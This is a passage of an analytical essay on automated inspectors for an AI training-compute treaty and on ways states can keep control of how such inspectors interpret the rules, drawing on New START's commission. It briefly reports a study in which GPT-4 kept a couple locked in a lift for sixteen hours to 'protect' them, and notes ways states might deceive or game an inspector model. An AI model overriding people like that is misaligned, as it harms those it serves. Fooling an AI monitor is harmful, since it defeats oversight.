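In one respect, a language model is better suited than fixed code to interpreting treaties. A program can take context and purpose into account, as Article 31 requires, only if its engineer has foreseen the case. Encoding A, for instance, never catches a developer who stops just short of the limit and resumes the next day. A language model that reads the developer's internal messages as well as the logs could detect that the developer stopped only to stay under the limit, and report the work before and after the pause as one run that exceeded it.

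A language model could also apply later agreements between the parties without waiting for a programmer. If the two governments formally adopted B's way of counting, an inspector that received their letters along with the treaty could use it the same day.

Some evidence suggests that models can do this kind of work. *Treaty-Following AI* reports that in 2025 researchers anonymously entered AI-written arguments in the prestigious Jessup competition, where students argue an imaginary international case. The judges gave the arguments average to superior marks, but thought their organisation was better than their legal analysis. Deeks and Hollis asked ChatGPT whether "national origin" in the convention against racial discrimination covers a person's current nationality. It said no, as the ICJ had, but the judgment is public, so ChatGPT may have learned the answer rather than worked it out.

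ChatGPT's readings did not always match the courts'. The Warsaw Convention makes airlines liable for certain injuries caused by an "accident". ChatGPT answered that neither ordinary people nor the convention's parties would have used the word for a flight attendant's failure to act. The U.S. Supreme Court, however, held in 2004 that refusing to help a sick passenger could be an accident. ChatGPT's reading is respectable, but an inspector that used it in the United States would be applying a rule that the Supreme Court had rejected.

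Attention to a rule's purpose can also lead a model to the wrong decision. He and colleagues gave GPT-4, an older model, the science-fiction writer Isaac Asimov's laws for robots, which forbid a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. They put it in charge of an imaginary lift during an outbreak of a deadly virus. When a couple asked to go down to the lobby, GPT-4 shut the doors to protect them, and it was still refusing to let them out sixteen hours later, when one of them was crying. An inspector that gave too much weight to the purpose of a training limit might similarly report a run well below 10^26 operations because the resulting model was dangerously capable.

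Flexibility also makes it harder for a state to know whether an activity is lawful. Under Encoding A, a developer can at least work out in advance whether a second job is lawful. With a language model, she would have to describe the job to the inspector's own model to find out. If the parties let her do that, she can also keep changing the description until the model approves it.

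## Ways to keep the power of interpretation with the parties

If the two governments in the training example want to decide for themselves whether the limit applies to each job or to each model, they can add a sentence to their agreement. But they won't have thought of every other question an inspector has to answer, so they also need ways to notice when it has answered one and to change answers they dislike. Several arrangements could do this, and the parties can combine them, though each has a drawback, usually a loss of secrecy or speed.

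### Making the encoding part of the agreement

The governments could attach the encoding to the agreement as an annex and approve them together, much as supporters of rules as code recommend for statutes. If the encoding is an ordinary program, each side's engineers can find the line that compares a job with the limit and explain it to the diplomats before anyone signs. The annex would also be part of the treaty's context under Article 31 of the Vienna Convention, so a court would consider it when interpreting the text.

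The parties then need a rule for conflicts between text and code. Suppose they choose encoding B, and the program identifies a model by its name. A developer trains a model with 7×10^25 operations, renames it for ordinary commercial reasons and trains it with another 5×10^25. The program counts two models and reports nothing, although both governments understood the text to forbid the second job. If the code prevails, the second job was lawful, and any developer can escape the limit by renaming a model. If the text prevails, the state has broken the agreement even though the official inspector let the job pass. The parties could compromise by letting the text prevail but excusing past conduct that the inspector cleared on complete and honest data.

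An annex keeps interpretive authority with the governments only if someone on each side understands it, which is realistic for a thousand lines of code but not for a language model. The parties could annex a digital fingerprint of the model to verify that the inspector still runs the agreed version, but they could not learn from the fingerprint how that version counts training runs.

Showing the parties the encoding also shows them exactly where the limit lies. Under A, a developer could plan a series of jobs that each stop just below it. But people have to know what a rule requires in order to follow it. Tax authorities publish their rules but not how they choose whom to audit, and the parties could likewise disclose how the inspector counts but not which records it cross-checks. This is harder with a language model, because it uses the same parameters to interpret the agreement and to detect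 false labels and hidden instructions. A state with its own copy of the model could practise deceiving it.

### Agreed test cases

Governments that can't read a model's parameters can still agree on the verdicts it should give. They could write 300 imaginary cases, decide each one, and refuse to use any version of the inspector that gets one wrong. One could be the two jobs in the training example. Others might shorten the gap between the jobs, change the data, or have the developer copy the model before continuing. If the parties decided these cases after concluding the treaty, their decisions would probably count as a subsequent agreement, whatever happened to the inspector.

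New START, a 2010 arms control treaty between the United States and Russia, provides a similar example. It limited their long-range nuclear forces and let each side's inspectors count the warheads on the other's missiles while a cover hid the warheads' design. The United States had shown the Russians how it fitted the cover on its Trident submarine missiles, and Russian inspectors later needed to know that it was still fitting the cover in the same way. In 2014 the two sides adopted a numerical test, so no inspector had to judge what "in the same manner" meant. The test is included in the collection that opens with the Bilateral Consultative Commission's *Agreement Number 1* (2012). The Americans would measure twice how far the top of the cover was from the top of the missile's third-stage motor. The average had to be within three centimetres of an agreed benchmark, which was 23 centimetres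 for one type of cover and 24 for the other.

A training limit has many more variables than a missile cover. If ten yes-or-no features of a job could affect the verdict, there are 2^10 = 1,024 combinations, and 300 cases cover fewer than a third of them. Even if the cases are chosen at random, a model that gets all 300 right could still be wrong about 1 percent of the time, which would mean 50 wrong verdicts if the data centres run 5,000 jobs a year. The model's developer might also train it on the agreed cases, so that it passes the test without applying the same reasoning elsewhere. The parties could keep some cases from the developer, but each government would still know them.

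### Updates that change a past verdict

The parties could also require the operator to run every new version on the old logs before installing it. If the new version gave a different verdict on any past case, the operator would have to treat the new version as a proposed amendment and wait for both governments to approve it. A switch from A to B, for example, would need approval because the new version would report the two jobs that the old one let pass. The check would also detect a more lenient version, which would report fewer violations and might otherwise lead the parties to think that behaviour had improved.

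New START's parties used a similar procedure for equipment. Under a September 2012 agreement, inspectors could bring devices to detect tampering with their sealed containers, but they first had to tell the other side the manufacturer and model. The other side had 30 days to agree or to refuse with reasons. Inspectors had to ask again if they wanted to use a different model.

Someone has to store the old logs, which may be as sensitive as the new ones, and the logs contain no examples of training methods invented later. A more serious problem is that each government gets a veto. A state that benefits from encoding A can block every version that applies B, so the reading in the first version stays in force even if it was accidental. Correcting a plain programming error also changes past verdicts, and a state that benefits from the error may insist that it was the right reading.

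An expiry date would weaken the veto. If each version lapsed after three years unless both governments renewed it, neither could preserve a reading by refusing to discuss it. However, the government that cared less about having an inspector would then have more leverage to demand the reading it wanted.

### An encoding from each party

Each government could write its own program to encode the rules, and both programs would run on the same logs. Two separate teams may interpret a rule differently without realising that they have made a choice. If their programs gave different results for a job, people appointed by both sides would review the case. Each program should apply to both states' data centres, because a government bound by its own program would be less tempted to make it unreasonably strict.

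Every disagreement reveals something about the inspected state. If the two encodings differ on 2 percent of 5,000 jobs a year, people must examine 100 cases, perhaps most of them lawful. To reveal less, the system could describe a case without naming the developer or the model, for instance as "two jobs on one model, each below the limit but together above it". That description is usually enough to decide what the rule means, though not to check the facts.

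The method also misses any assumption that both teams share. Engineers on both sides may think of a training run as a single job, so both programs would apply A even if the two governments meant B. Two language models trained on much the same text are at least as likely to share an assumption.

### A third verdict

An inspector that can only report a violation or stay silent has to decide open questions itself. The parties could let it also report a third verdict, "the text does not settle this". In the training example, it would tell both governments that one state had done two jobs on the same model, that each job was below the limit but the total was above it, and that the agreement did not specify whether to add them. The parties would then learn of any question the inspector had recognised as open, instead of having it settled leniently by the inspector's silence.

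A programmer can write this verdict into the code wherever she notices she is making a choice. An operator could ask a language model for a verdict under several methods of interpretation and report any case where the answers differ. But someone must decide how much disagreement makes a case unsettled. If models disagreed as often as they did on the most disputed rule in the study by He and colleagues, governments would soon stop reading the reports. If the inspector sends governments too few cases, it is deciding open questions by treating them as clear, as American judges could under *Chevron*.

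Diplomats may object that they left the term vague on purpose. States often sign a treaty because each can tell its own public that the disputed phrase means what it wanted. If an inspector reports that the text does not settle the matter, that reopens the argument they had avoided, possibly at a bad time. This is a real drawback, but an inspector with only two verdicts doesn't preserve the compromise either, because it applies one side's meaning and the other side may not find out.

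The parties could make the third verdict less provocative by agreeing in advance that an unsettled case is not a violation. This would fit the traditional view that states may do whatever international law does not forbid, which lawyers call the *Lotus* principle after a 1927 case. The inspector could then report only how many cases of each kind came up each year. In the training example, this rule has the same immediate result as encoding A, but both governments would know how much training was happening in the gap.

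### Weighing the inspector's reasons

The governments could instead agree that neither has to accept the inspector's reading of the agreement. Like an agency's view under *Skidmore*, the reading would carry weight only to the extent that its reasoning was persuasive. If the inspector reported the two jobs as one violation, it would have to explain why it had added them together, and the accused state could answer that the agreement limits "a training run" and that these were two.

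This protects a state from a harsh reading but does little about a lenient one, because the inspector gives no reasons when it reports nothing. The parties could ask it to explain a random sample of the cases it cleared. Suppose a lenient reading affects 25 of the year's 5,000 jobs. If the inspector explains 1 percent of its verdicts, the chance that the sample includes at least one of those 25 is 1 − 0.99^25, or about 22 percent. If it explains 5 percent, the chance rises to about 72 percent, but the other government then learns about 250 jobs, most of which don't concern it.

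A language model's stated reasons may not be what produced its verdict. They are still useful, because an argument can be sound whatever its origin. But a persuasive explanation of one verdict doesn't show that the model will decide the next case the same way. Busy officials may also follow the AI inspector without weighing its reasons, much as Stiglitz suspects busy courts do with agencies.

### A joint commission

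Most of these arrangements eventually send a question to people from both sides. The parties could set up a permanent commission to answer such questions and make its interpretations binding, as the NAFTA governments did. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*, Rose Gottemoeller, the lead American negotiator of New START, says that all American nuclear arms control treaties have had such a commission. New START's was the Bilateral Consultative Commission, which had to meet in Geneva at least twice a year unless the parties agreed otherwise.

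*Bilateral Consultative Commission (BCC)* (2010), a fact sheet from the State Department's Bureau of Verification, Compliance, and Implementation, sets out the commission's powers. The commission could resolve questions about compliance, decide how the treaty applied to a new kind of weapon, and change technical provisions in the treaty's protocol and annexes. It could not change the parties' substantive rights or obligations, which would have required an amendment and the US Senate's consent. The fact sheet lists no general power to issue binding interpretations, but since the treaty had only two parties, a reading that both delegations accepted would be hard for either government to disown. The commission's discussions were confidential, but its written agreements were public unless it decided otherwise.

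Some of the commission's work was openly interpretive. Before inspectors examined a submarine's missile, the host had to display the missile's identification number "directly on" its launcher. In its published *New START BCC Plenary Statements (from BCC VI)* (2013), the commission recorded that both sides had agreed on a convenient reading, under which a sign on a stand or cone beside the launcher's hatch would do. A sign next to a hatch is not directly on it in the ordinary sense, so a strict inspector could otherwise have reported a violation.

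The commission also rewrote treaty provisions. In 2015 it replaced the first sentence of a paragraph on exchanging data from missile tests, without going back to either legislature. The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) quotes the paragraph "as modified by BCC Agreement No. 6", so anyone can find out what the rule is and who changed it, which a silent amendment would prevent.

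The commission was less successful when an interpretation of the treaty affected the size of the two arsenals. A launcher stopped counting towards the treaty's limits once its owner had made it unable to launch missiles, in a way the other side could confirm. The United States disabled four launch tubes on each of its 14 Trident submarines and stopped counting all 56. It apparently disabled them by removing the gas generators that eject the missiles and bolting the covers shut. Russia objected that American crews could reverse the work. The United States answered that the treaty didn't require the change to be permanent and that Russian inspectors could keep checking the tubes.

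Pavel Podvig, an analyst of Russian nuclear forces, at first thought Russia was probably right, because a right to confirm the result presumably meant that Russia had to be satisfied with it. In an update to *New START controversies* (2018), he conceded that Russia's case might be weaker, because the protocol allowed any one of several procedures. The treaty entitled Russia to a demonstration if it had doubts, but did not require the demonstration to convince Russia. In 2017 the two governments considered a joint statement that they had agreed to disagree, but they did not issue even that.

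While the parties disagreed, the United States kept applying its own reading to its own submarines. A deadlocked commission in the training example would have the same effect. If the inspector already used encoding A, it would keep using A until both sides agreed on something else, and the state that preferred A would have no reason to hurry.

SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, counted 19 meetings of the commission and 328 inspections under the treaty. Then the wider relationship between the two countries collapsed. Bugos (2023) reports in *Understanding the Dispute Over New START* that Russia called off a session planned for November 2022 at the last minute and suspended the treaty the following February, still complaining about the 56 launchers. Russia refused to attend any more sessions. The exchange of missile-test data also stopped, because the parties had to agree in the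 commission on how many tests it would cover. The treaty expired on 5 February 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*.

The commission cannot fairly be blamed for the war in Ukraine, but its record suggests that a joint body works well for signs and measuring devices and much less well when one side benefits from the existing interpretation. A neutral tribunal could break a deadlock, but the parties would have to give it their interpretive authority.

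The limit on the commission's powers would also cause trouble in the training example. Switching from A to B would make 1.2×10^26 operations on one model unlawful where the inspector had previously allowed them, even though it looks like a technical change in counting. A government that wanted to avoid its legislature would call the switch an interpretation, and one that wanted to block it would call it an amendment. An earlier commission ran into a similar problem after it produced agreements in 1997 on which missile defences the ABM Treaty covered. According to the U.S. Senate's *Senate Executive Report 111-6*, the Russian parliament then refused to let another treaty, START II, take effect until the United States had ratified those agreements. The United States did not ratify them, and START II never took effect.

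### What draft AI treaties provide

*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, from If Anyone Builds It, gives much of this power to an international agency. It defines a training run in the same words as the *Tentative Draft*. Its writers offer it as an illustration and say they are not well versed in international law.

Under the draft, the agency's Director-General proposes changes to technical definitions, and an Executive Council of 15 states decides on them. If delay would pose a security risk, the Director-General can immediately change the limits on training, the size of the computer clusters that need monitoring, and the boundaries of restricted research. Such a change lasts 30 days unless the Council approves it. The Council seeks consensus for 24 hours, then votes by a majority of those present. Since ten members make a quorum, six states could decide for every party to the treaty.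 A conference of all the parties sets overall policy and elects ten of the Council's members, but it can revise the annexes only on the Council's recommendation.

Adding up successive jobs on one model would presumably count as changing a technical definition, which the Director-General may only propose. But to stop such jobs, the Director-General could immediately lower the draft's separate limit on post-training. The draft also comes close to inviting the agency to change the rule by applying it, because it provides that the scope of dangerous AI activities may be "elaborated and modified through the operation of the Treaty".

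The draft settles some questions that programmers would otherwise face. Computers can perform arithmetic at different levels of precision, and a developer might claim that low-precision operations should count for less. The draft requires the inspector to use the actual number of operations or the equivalent number at a standard precision, whichever is higher.

Its writers preferred speed to unanimity because they fear that a single violation could be catastrophic. A commission that meets twice a year may also be too slow for a field in which methods change within months. But a state that expects to lose votes might not join. *Treaty-Following AI* suggests that the parties could write special rules of interpretation into a treaty or set up an arbitration body for it, which would at least let them choose the interpreter before they knew who would benefit.

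### Wording that survives new technology

Better wording could reduce the number of questions that reach an inspector. Canfil (2026), in *Convergent Flexibility*, argues that precise rules work well for familiar technology and badly for anything new, although diplomats often assume that better wording means more precise wording. He also distinguishes two kinds of imprecise wording that people tend to confuse. A vague term, such as "large", has no sharp boundary, so each side can defend its own reading. A general term, such as "vehicle", covers a broad category, so a ban on vehicles would have covered the first cars, which a ban on horse-drawn carriages would have missed.

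Canfil tested this with a writing contest, offering about $25,000 in prizes, for 450 law students and lawyers, mostly with links to leading American law schools. They advised on an imaginary treaty that allowed each country 1,000 "restricted" satellites. Some saw a new satellite that differed only slightly from older ones, and others saw one with an unusual path shaped by the combined gravity of the Earth, Sun and Moon. The treaty's definition was either specific, referring for example to a "planetary barycenter" (the centre of mass that a satellite circles), or more general, referring to a "gravitational centerpoint". Some participants advised a neutral registration office, and the rest advised the government that had invented the satellite and wanted to launch it.

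Participants readily applied the specific wording to the familiar satellite but were reluctant to apply it to the novel one, a difference Canfil found substantial on a seven-point scale. With the general wording, participants tended to think the treaty restricted both. Working for the interested government made no statistically significant difference to their conclusions, but these advisers based their arguments more on the damage to their client's reputation and less on the plain meaning of the text.

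The experiment is stronger evidence for using general wording than for the claim that vague wording divides people. The imprecise version of the treaty combined two general provisions with two vague ones, so no group saw vague provisions without general ones. All the participants had also studied at American law schools, and lawyers in Washington and Beijing might agree with each other less readily.

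Canfil's main historical example is the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993, which has long lists of specific substances. Russian agents used a novichok nerve agent in the English city of Salisbury in 2018, when novichoks were not on the lists. But the convention also bans any toxic chemical that a state means to use for a prohibited purpose, and Britain accused Russia of breaching it, so Canfil is wrong to conclude that other states could not find Russia in breach. The lists mainly determine which chemicals states must declare and inspectors routinely check. Updating them took more than two years, and the agent that poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny in August 2020 was still not on them.

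The example is more useful for AI inspectors than Canfil's reading suggests. An inspector built to check only the lists would have reported nothing, even though the convention's text forbade the weapon. The two states in the training example could copy the convention's structure by limiting "all computation used to develop a model" and putting the counting rules in an annex that a commission can revise. The general phrase would cover both training jobs, and probably the practice problems that an older model wrote for a new one. But the annex would always lag behind new methods, so a clean report would show only that the inspector had found nothing that the annex covered.
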